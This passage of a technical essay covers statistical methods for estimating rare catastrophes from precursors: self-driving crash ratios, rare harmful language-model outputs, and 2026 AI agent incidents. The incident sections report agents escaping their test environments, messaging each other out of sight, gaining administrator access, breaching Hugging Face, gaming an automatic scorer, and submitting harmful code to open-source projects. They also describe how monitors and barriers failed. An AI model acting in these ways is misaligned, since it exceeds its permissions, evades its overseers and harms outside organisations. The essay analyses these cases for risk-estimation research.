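An analyst could try to estimate deaths sooner by borrowing a severity ratio from human driving, much as safety managers have used Heinrich's triangle. At the human rates above, one death occurs for every 132 airbag crashes. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 78 airbag crashes gives an estimate of 0.6 deaths in 271 million miles. Human drivers also have one death for about every 18 serious crashes, which gives an estimate of 0.17 deaths from Waymo's three serious crashes.

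Borrowing a ratio means assuming that deaths fall by the same percentage as the less severe crashes. That percentage is 82% in one estimate and 95% in the other, which is why the estimates differ by a factor of 3.5. The calculation adds no evidence that either percentage holds for deaths.

The data do allow a test at the next lower level of severity, from airbag crashes to serious ones. Human drivers have one serious crash for every 7.5 airbag crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 78 airbag crashes would have come with about 10 serious ones, but there were only three. If the human ratio applied to Waymo's cars, the chance of three or fewer would be under 1%. The ratio therefore does not hold for Waymo, and using it overestimates the number of serious crashes. Waymo's cars may crash at lower speeds because they are never driven by people who are drunk or racing.

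Serious crashes, on the other hand, could turn fatal more often than they do with human drivers. NHTSA's records for all companies contain 218 injury crashes along with the two deaths. Human drivers have about one death per 320 injury crashes, a ratio that predicts 0.7 deaths here. At that rate, the chance of two or more deaths is 15%, so this record neither supports nor refutes the human ratio. If both deaths involved driverless Waymo cars, however, the lower estimate of 0.17 deaths would be hard to defend, because it implies only about a 1% chance of two or more.

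An average ratio holds only while the mix of events stays the same, and automation changes the mix of crashes. eWeek reports that, in the analysis of 56 million miles, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists. The ratio of cyclist and motorcyclist crashes to intersection crashes was therefore 4.5 times as high as for human drivers (18% divided by 4%).

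How much self-driving cars would reduce deaths depends on kinds of crashes that may rarely appear in the record of minor crashes. About 27% of fatal crashes happen at intersections. If self-driving cars prevented 96% of these and 82% of all other fatal crashes, deaths would fall by about 86%. If they prevented 96% at intersections but none elsewhere, deaths would fall by only 26%.

A ratio from human driving is most plausible for crashes that other people cause. Of the crashes that Song and colleagues studied, 62% were rear-end collisions, and in 41% the self-driving car had already stopped. When a human driver hits a stationary car from behind, the severity depends mainly on that driver's speed and on the vehicles, and much less on who or what was controlling the car in front. An analyst could use data from ordinary traffic to estimate a separate ratio for this type of crash.

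Human driving provides no comparable record for crashes caused by the machine's own errors. In October 2021, a tiny rounding discrepancy shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car, and the car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. A ratio from human driving includes few events like these, and it can't be used to estimate how often slightly different versions of them would kill someone.

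Cars that run the same software can also fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the Assembly's paper. The limits calculated above assume that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, and a faulty update could violate both assumptions. If an update caused one death per 10 million miles and engineers took a week to find and withdraw it, the expected number of deaths at 4 million miles a week would be 0.4, about eight times the number for human drivers over the same distance. The fleet's earlier minor crashes would have given no warning, because the fault did not exist when they happened.

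## Estimating rare language-model outputs from commoner ones

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random from a probability distribution it calculates. The same query can therefore produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time. Researchers can repeat a query a thousand times under identical conditions, which is impossible with a flight. If 3 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the query is a precursor with a p of about 0.3%.

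Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but widely used models answer billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 test queries without a harmful answer rule out only rates above 0.3%. At a billion queries a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3 million harmful answers daily.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They measure these probabilities in a small sample of queries, find how quickly the highest ones rise as the sample grows, and extrapolate to the number of queries expected in deployment.

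The fit uses a transformed score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), where P is the elicitation probability. If 1 in n queries has a score of at least ψ, the method assumes that

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

for the highest scores, and estimates a and b from the top ten. In a sample of 1,000 queries, these ten run from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in n divides −ln P by the same factor. If P is 10⁻⁶ for the top 1 in 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the top 1 in 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. It should then fall to 2.67 at 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 at 1 in 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries would elicit the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. If P at 1 in 100 had been 10⁻⁵, the exponent would shrink by only a fifth at each step, and the forecast at 1 in 100,000 would be 0.3%.

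The straight line corresponds to a shape parameter of zero in the extreme value formula for traffic conflicts, so the method assumes a value that small samples of conflicts could not determine. The line also implies that a large enough set of queries will include one that elicits the behaviour almost every time it is used. Jones and colleagues support the assumption by analogy with training, where a model's errors fall along a similar line as computation increases.

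In their main tests, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out dangerous instructions on each of 10 chemical and 9 biological topics. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. They tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and their base models. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a keyword in it.

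They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions. They varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and asked questions with two possible answers, one of which meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving the model's own data elsewhere.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a lognormal curve to the whole sample instead of a line to the top ten.

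| Quantity forecast | Error of top-ten fit | Error of lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence in 10,000–90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that make the keyword likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in 10,000–500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

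For the highest probability of the harmful sentence, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. Overall, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high. The error for misaligned choices was small partly because of easy cases, where the sample already contained a system prompt that made the bad answer more likely than not. Without those cases, the error was 0.19.

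A model can word harmful instructions in many ways, so one specific sentence is a narrow stand-in for them. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained the keyword. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

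They acknowledge that a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the sample, and that a small sample may not reach the part of the tail where the line holds. They expect the method to extend to millions or billions of queries with "only slightly more extrapolation", but they did not test forecasts at that scale. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and their tests covered fewer than three.

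### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting, the standard form of staged sampling, reaches the rare event itself instead of extrapolating to it. The researcher chooses a score that measures progress towards the event and a series of rising thresholds, the last of which defines the event. Anything that passes one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so

P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(event | last level before it).

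Suppose there are four stages, and 1 run in 10 gets through each. The probability of the event is 0.1⁴, or 10⁻⁴. To estimate this directly with a standard error of 10%, a researcher needs about 100 occurrences, and therefore a million runs. With splitting, the researcher could start 3,600 runs, of which about 360 would reach level 1, then restart 3,600 runs from those 360 states, and so on. The relative variances of the four fractions add up to

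4 × 0.9/(0.1 × 3,600) = 0.01,

which again gives a standard error of 10%. The total is 14,400 runs, about a seventieth of the number for direct sampling, and most of them cover only part of the path. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ and nine such stages, direct sampling would take 100 billion runs and splitting about 73,000.

A precursor programme has to assume that catastrophes pass through the kinds of event it records. In splitting, the definition of the levels guarantees this, so there is no equivalent of u, the rate of catastrophes without a recorded precursor. Splitting also doesn't assume that barriers fail independently. Each stage restarts from states that the previous stage reached, so the measured fractions reflect any cause that disables several safeguards together.

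Even with levels, a limited number of runs can miss some paths to the event. The figures above assume that all states at a level are equally likely to lead further. Suppose instead that 1 in 1,000 of the states at level 1 leads to the event half the time, while the rest do so 1 time in 2,000. The two kinds contribute equally to the total of 10⁻⁴. With 360 states at level 1, there is a 70% chance that none is the dangerous kind, and the estimate will then be about half the true value. Otherwise, it will be nearly double or higher. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a single estimate is usually too low.

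Splitting is hard to apply to text because text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore works with activations, the numbers a model calculates internally before it outputs a token. The rare event is a particular token becoming the model's top-ranked token after a random input. The score is the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token, which starts negative and reaches zero when the event occurs. At each level, the algorithm discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the others, and moves the copies at random while keeping their scores at or above the level.

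The guarantee is weaker because the algorithm draws activations from a distribution fitted to those that real inputs produce, and some of the drawn activations may not correspond to any possible text. The product of the fractions is therefore a probability under the fitted distribution, which can differ from the probability for real inputs.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to the text a model generates. The algorithm generates many answers to one query in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in the smaller groups, drops some from the larger ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total probability stays unchanged.

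For example, suppose 95 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and 5 look dangerous. The algorithm could run 50 continuations from each group. Each continuation of a harmless-looking answer would have a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019, and each continuation of a dangerous-looking one a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001. If 10 of the dangerous-looking continuations end in the event and none of the others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%. Harmless-looking answers stay in the sample, so one that turns harmful at the last moment still counts. The estimate is unbiased however the algorithm groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

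### Reweighting answers from an altered model

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered version of the model that shows the unwanted behaviour more often, and then corrects for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model does. The estimate from N answers of the altered model is

(1/N) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

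where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of an occurrence. Suppose that 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each has this weight. The estimate is 100/2,000/500 = 10⁻⁴. Direct sampling would have had only a 5% chance of finding even one harmful answer among 500.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Its relative variance is

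(1 − r + D)/(rN),

where r is the share of the altered model's answers that are harmful, and D measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different harmful answers. In the example, r is 0.2 and D is zero, so the standard error is 9%.

An uneven alteration can be much worse than this suggests. Suppose that half of the original model's harmful probability belongs to answers that the altered model gives only once in a million. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of them, so the estimate will be half the true value, even though the weights in the sample look stable. If one did appear, it would count as 50 occurrences and raise the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high.

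Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use trial samples to choose one altered model, from a range of candidates, that should give precise estimates. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model in steps and limit each step according to how uneven the importance weights have become.

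Yang and colleagues also explain that splitting is hard to apply to many real failures because no natural score shows how close a run came to the event. An AI agent, for example, either deletes important data or doesn't. The ideal score would be the probability of eventually reaching the event from the current point in the run, but at the start of the run that is the probability the researcher is trying to estimate. Their method instead uses a separate search signal that only has to rise with the chance of the event, such as the probability of issuing a delete command. If the signal misses some of the ways the failure can happen, the altered model may miss them too.

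### Accuracy and cost

The four papers tested different models and events, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Source | Models | Rare output | Rarest probability checked | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, April | Five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | Harmful, flattering or invented answers | About 10⁻⁴ | 10–20 times fewer samples than direct sampling |
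| Parulekar and Liu, July | Three small models with 1, 2 and 4 layers | A given token as first choice | About 10⁻⁹ | More than the main rival method |
| Yang and colleagues, September | GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model | Mostly given tokens anywhere in the text | About 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 times more efficient than direct sampling below 10⁻⁷ |
| Liu and colleagues, October | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Toxic stories and harmful answers | About 10⁻⁵ for stories, 10⁻³ for answers | About half the samples of direct sampling, at best, for stories |

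The largest gain is for the appearance of particular tokens, which is not a failure. Yang and colleagues chose these events because they could check the answer. A model calculates the probability of every possible next token at each step, so adding up the target's probabilities along ordinary runs gives a reference value with an error of about 1%, even for tokens that never appear. No such calculation is available for a harmful plan or a deleted database. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small, 128 samples put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the reference, averaged over events.

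Parulekar and Liu took their reference values from 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in that sample, so even the reference value for such an event has a relative standard error of 48%. The best method also depended on how errors were weighted. Splitting generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but a rival method that tends to overestimate did better under a heavy penalty for underestimates. A developer worried about false reassurance might reasonably prefer the rival. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and warn against treating them as safety guarantees.

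For toxic stories, Liu and colleagues report that their average estimate came within 1% of the reference in one version of the method. This agreement overstates the method's precision. The reference of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million samples, so its standard error is 28%. The estimate is an average over 40 runs, and the standard deviation between single runs was larger than the probability being estimated. Efficiency relative to direct sampling is a better measure. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling with the best groupings, but more than five times less efficient with random ones.

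The same test included the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues. With 14,336 samples per run, its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from direct sampling. The method's tenfold to twentyfold saving therefore may not carry over to other tasks, but the test is not conclusive because the developers of a competing method ran it.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query. This is enough to check probabilities of 10⁻³, but a probability of 10⁻⁴ would produce only about one harmful answer. They report values as low as 5 × 10⁻¹² for individual queries, and nobody has tested whether estimates that small are accurate.

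All these methods work best with access to a model's internal calculations. A company can apply them to its own models, but outside researchers usually can't unless the model is open. The weighted ensemble method can work without this access by grouping unfinished answers by the grader's score alone, though this usually makes it somewhat less precise.

### The choice of queries and grader

Each method estimates how often a fixed model produces an output that a grader classifies as the event, either for one query or for a stated distribution of queries. Changing the model, the grader or the queries can change this rate by orders of magnitude.

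Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ of giving a harmful answer to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The most effective rewording raised that probability to 0.19, about 200,000 times as high. If all 26 wordings were equally common and the other 25 were safe, the average probability would be about 0.007. But a user who had found the effective wording would need only about five attempts on average to get a harmful answer.

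Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They suggest sampling queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast during deployment. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups. Real users will also ask about things that no test query covered.

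The grader is usually another model, and its mistakes matter more as the event becomes rarer. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, the estimate will be about 100 times too high, and more samples will only make the wrong figure more precise. If the grader instead missed half of the harmful answers and made no other mistakes, the estimate would be half the true rate.

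Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its single most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. But a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The 74% figure therefore depends heavily on how often their grader makes this error. They also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways that a grader fails to detect.

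Even with a perfect grader, the probability of a harmful output depends on how harm is defined. In one test by Liu and colleagues, lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Their method could reuse its earlier samples to estimate the new probability. The two importance sampling methods gave estimates about 60% too low because their samples were concentrated on stories that met the original threshold of 5.

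### From a harmful output to a catastrophe

An output is rarely the end of the pathway. If a model gives someone dangerous instructions, that person must also intend harm, obtain the materials, carry out the steps correctly and escape detection. The full calculation is

catastrophe rate = queries per year × probability of harmful output × probability that the output leads to catastrophe.

Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day and one answer in a billion contains such instructions, which amounts to 365 of these answers a year. If 1 in a million of them leads to a catastrophe, the rate is about 0.0004 catastrophes a year. If 1 in 10,000 does, the rate is about 0.04 a year. Sampling the model more efficiently cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because researchers can repeatedly sample the model's answers but not what people do with them. The probability that an answer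 leads to a catastrophe also depends on who is asking. Most of the 365 answers might go to people testing the model's safeguards, while a determined attacker would keep trying until an attempt succeeded.

An agent can do harm directly because it runs code and uses other software. Access controls, backups and human supervision may still prevent a delete command from causing lasting damage. Researchers could simulate these barriers and have the grader check what remains at the end, so that the estimate covers more of the pathway to harm. The result would then depend on whether the simulated barriers fail as often as real ones, and for the same reasons.

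Longer tasks also make importance sampling harder, because the weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If the original and altered models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at every token, the weight changes by a factor of 11 over 50 tokens and by about 10²¹ over 1,000. Yang and colleagues checked their token estimates only on texts of up to 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues studied only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. To cover a conversation, they would also need a model of how the user responds at each turn, and any error in that model would carry over into the estimate.

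## Whether AI incidents can serve as precursors of AI catastrophes

In 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked real organisations without being told to. The known damage was limited and no catastrophe followed. If these incidents are precursors, counting them might help to estimate the rate of AI catastrophes, but only if p, the probability that such an incident leads to a catastrophe, can also be estimated.

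### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident involved OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model that can run programs and use tools, had its own computer environment with no direct access to the internet or to other agents, but the agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, gained administrator-level access to some of them, and copied private data and code.

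The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that this attack had precursors of its own.

| Date | What agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet and failed | None described |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving each other notes on a shared software service | None described |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the same service | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
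| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the service and scanned the research network | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service crash | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes |
| 8 July | A day after tests resumed, agents found new ways to exchange notes and reach the internet | None until 19 July |

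Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

No barrier at OpenAI is known to have stopped the attack. It wound down on 12 and 13 July as many agents' runs ended. OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, could not establish why so many runs had ended at once. An analyst scoring the event would need to know whether the runs reached a time limit, which would count as a barrier, or were interrupted for an unrelated reason, which would count as luck.

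Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement only on 20 July, after an alert about other agents that had taken over part of its research systems. It then stopped the tests and cut off the agents' network access.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies.

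### Ten runs out of 122

On 28 July, security staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test. They contained the problem within about an hour. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

AISI counted 19 such actions. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's account of the most serious one, in which an agent submitted harmful code to open-source software and used social engineering to get it approved. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

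Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. A 95% interval for the underlying rate q contains every value for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|10/122 − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/122).

Solving for q gives a range from about 4.5% to 14.4%. This assumes that the runs were independent and shared one rate, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 44 for other models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions must have occurred in one or two runs, so Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in eight or nine of its 43 runs, or about 20%. The share was 3% or 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other models. If AlgeriaTech's figures are right, the average of 8% describes none of the models well, and a different mix of models would have produced a different average.

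The 8% also can't be treated as a deployment rate, because the test conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and, according to AlgeriaTech, switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity in both models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model is commercially available in the configuration tested. AISI also gave the agents a hacking task, which most users never do.

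An OpenAI experiment suggests that safeguards can matter a great deal. When its models ran with the software and standing instructions of its commercial products, their tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. Applying that factor to AISI's 8% would have little meaning, because it comes from a different test and from one company's safeguards.

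The 8% measures how often precursors occurred under these conditions, not the probability of catastrophe. The only evidence about p in the 122 runs is that all 10 incidents ended without catastrophe, which rules out only values above 26%, with 95% confidence. Few people would put p near 26% for a failed attempt to alter an open-source project, but they would base that judgment on knowledge of how such projects review code, not on these runs.

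### Copies of one model

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found and used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

An analyst who treated the 700 agents as independent precursors, all with harmless outcomes, could use the rule of three to conclude that p is below 0.4%. Counting the attack as a single precursor with one harmless outcome rules out only values of p above 95%. This second limit is more than 200 times higher, but it is much closer to what the evidence supports because the agents did not act separately.

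Most of the agents were copies of the same model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the rest to one internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Copies of a model start with the same tendencies, so a situation that leads one copy to cheat is likely to lead others to do the same.

Many of the agents also had the same problem. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. With a different set of tasks, the same model might have produced far fewer incidents.

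The agents then recruited each other. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to that agent.

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much such dependence reduces the value of a sample. If the outcomes of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents provide as much information about the average rate as

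n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.1, which is an invented figure, 1,200 agents are worth about 10 independent trials. Even with a ρ of 0.01, they are worth only about 92. The result can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a ρ of 0.1, launching another 10,000 copies would add almost nothing.

Of the board users, 58% joined the attack. If the agents were independent, the 95% interval for that share would be 56% to 61%, but with 10 effective trials it would be roughly 28% to 89%.

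To measure ρ, a developer could run many batches of agents, with no way for one batch to affect another, and see how much the results vary between batches. The agents that OpenAI launched on different days in July ended up on the same message board, so they cannot serve as independent batches.

The barriers were also linked. The agents needed the shared software service to install programs, and it was meant to let them do this without direct internet access. Once they learned to misuse it, they could both communicate and reach the internet. This is a common-cause failure, like the clogged waste pipe that disabled both drains in the block of flats. OpenAI has since concluded that its security controls need to be independent of one another.

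Earlier incidents may have made later ones more likely. OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the attack was in training while agents had access to the earlier message board and the internet, and that training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. An AI precursor can become part of the training that shapes the next model, whereas a relief valve that sticks open at one reactor doesn't make valves at other reactors more likely to stick. An analyst therefore cannot assume that past and future AI incidents are independent.

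### Pathways to an AI catastrophe

To estimate p, an analyst also has to define the catastrophe and list the ways an incident could lead to it, as the NRC does for core damage.

Loss of control is one of the AI catastrophes under discussion. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of the term and found no consensus. The definitions differ on whether the AI system must be more intelligent than humans or only sufficiently capable, and on whether people could ever regain control.

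Stix and colleagues sorted 12 scenarios from the literature into three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The Hugging Face attack looks like a deviation. Its p is presumably much higher for bounded loss of control than for extinction. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

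An adequate list of pathways would trace each one from an initiating event, such as an agent leaving its test environment, through each barrier to a defined outcome. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found no established way to break loss of control into such steps. They add that a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable initiating event, so an event tree would have no starting point.

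The prospects are better for cyberattacks in which people misuse AI. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, lists the steps attackers take, and analysts have decades of data on real attacks. The organisation SaferAI has used both to build quantitative risk models. Such a model could cover part of what happened at Hugging Face, because the agents did many of the things human attackers do. But analysts cannot use data on human attackers to estimate the chance that people would fail to regain control of an AI system.

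That chance may depend on the agents' goals, and accounts of the July attack differ on what those were. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test. An agent with a broader goal might have used the same access very differently, so an average over past incidents could be a poor guide to p.

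### Barriers

Barrier tests could be used to estimate p if they were as demanding as real incidents. A developer with a single barrier would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the barrier fails less than 1 time in 1,000. With two independent barriers, about 90 tests of each without a failure would show that each fails less than about 1 time in 30, and the upper bound on the probability that both fail would be close to 1 in 1,000.

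OpenAI has begun to test one such barrier. In some of its products, a second model reviews risky actions before the agent can carry them out. OpenAI applied this reviewer to records from the July incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. This is encouraging, but the agents in those records were acting without the reviewer in place. If it had blocked them, they might have tried something else, as they did after OpenAI closed the first routes to the internet.

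People also have to respond to a warning. The alert on 27 June worked, but staff allowed the test to go on. After the alert on 5 July they shut down the shared service, and after the one on 19 July they stopped the tests. Three alerts are far too few to estimate how reliably staff respond, but they show that detection and response need separate probabilities.

Outsiders can learn little about either from published documents. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI developer reconstructed from public safety frameworks and laws, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents did not specify who had the authority to pause or restrict a deployment, or who was responsible for reporting incidents.

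They also asked whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough. At Hugging Face, agents took nearly 13 hours to get from running code on a single machine to controlling several groups of machines. A warning after 30 minutes would have left hours to respond, but it would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Faster agents would leave less time, so the same monitoring would be a less reliable barrier.

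### Changes between model versions

OpenAI's data contain direct evidence against stationarity, the assumption that rates and probabilities stay the same. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind the attack, the overall rate at which agents communicated without permission stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Anyone who had measured the severity ratio early in training and assumed it was fixed would have predicted too few serious cases later.

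OpenAI blocked the agents' known routes out on 5 and 6 July, but agents had found new ones by 8 July. Engineers who replace a faulty valve can usually expect fewer failures of that kind. Blocking the routes did not have the same lasting effect because the agents still tended to look for a way out.

The incident data also go out of date when developers retire a model. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal research model, so nobody can collect more incidents from it. Its successors will have different abilities and safeguards, so the value of p for that model may not apply to them.

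Stationarity would hold well enough if a developer kept one model and its safeguards unchanged long enough to collect the data needed. Otherwise, an analyst would have to pool data across versions, which requires knowing how much rates vary between them. Quigley and colleagues pooled data from 59 types of train derailment in a similar way, but they could treat those types as members of one population. Successive AI models become more capable, so the next model is not a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones.

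Safeguards can also weaken while the model stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues describe how ordinary variations in daily work can gradually make safeguards less independent and less suited to the system they protect.

### Incidents that nobody detects

Estimating the precursor rate requires counting either all incidents or a known share of them. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs and found much of the activity from before July by searching old records after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Such a search can increase the number of known incidents even if the underlying rate has not changed.

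Even an investigation of a known incident can miss things. Wijk and colleagues examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents, but their data lacked a small part of the activity. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Forum commenters on the *Brief independent investigation* objected that OpenAI had limited the investigation to one week in July and could redact the published findings. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

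Automatic monitors also miss some incidents in ordinary operation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI.

A developer could estimate how many incidents go undetected by having two monitors check the same runs. Suppose the first monitor finds 40 incidents and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second monitor found half of the first monitor's incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, there were 60 in total. The two monitors together found 50, so they missed about 10. This calculation assumes that the monitors miss incidents independently of each other. Two monitors built on similar models might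 miss the same incidents, and the estimate of 10 would then be too low.

Public databases have a larger problem because they rely mostly on news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rising count could mean greater risk, wider use of AI or more media attention. The researchers tested their methods on self-driving cars, for which California's compulsory reports provide both collisions and miles driven. The public database contained 75 incidents over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. For deepfakes, nobody records anything comparable to miles driven, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of deepfake software on a code-sharing site.

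A developer knows how many runs its agents have completed, but that number may be the wrong measure of exposure. OpenAI found that agents it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. A thousand long runs could therefore produce more incidents than a thousand short ones, even with the same model and tasks.

### Systems that recognise a test

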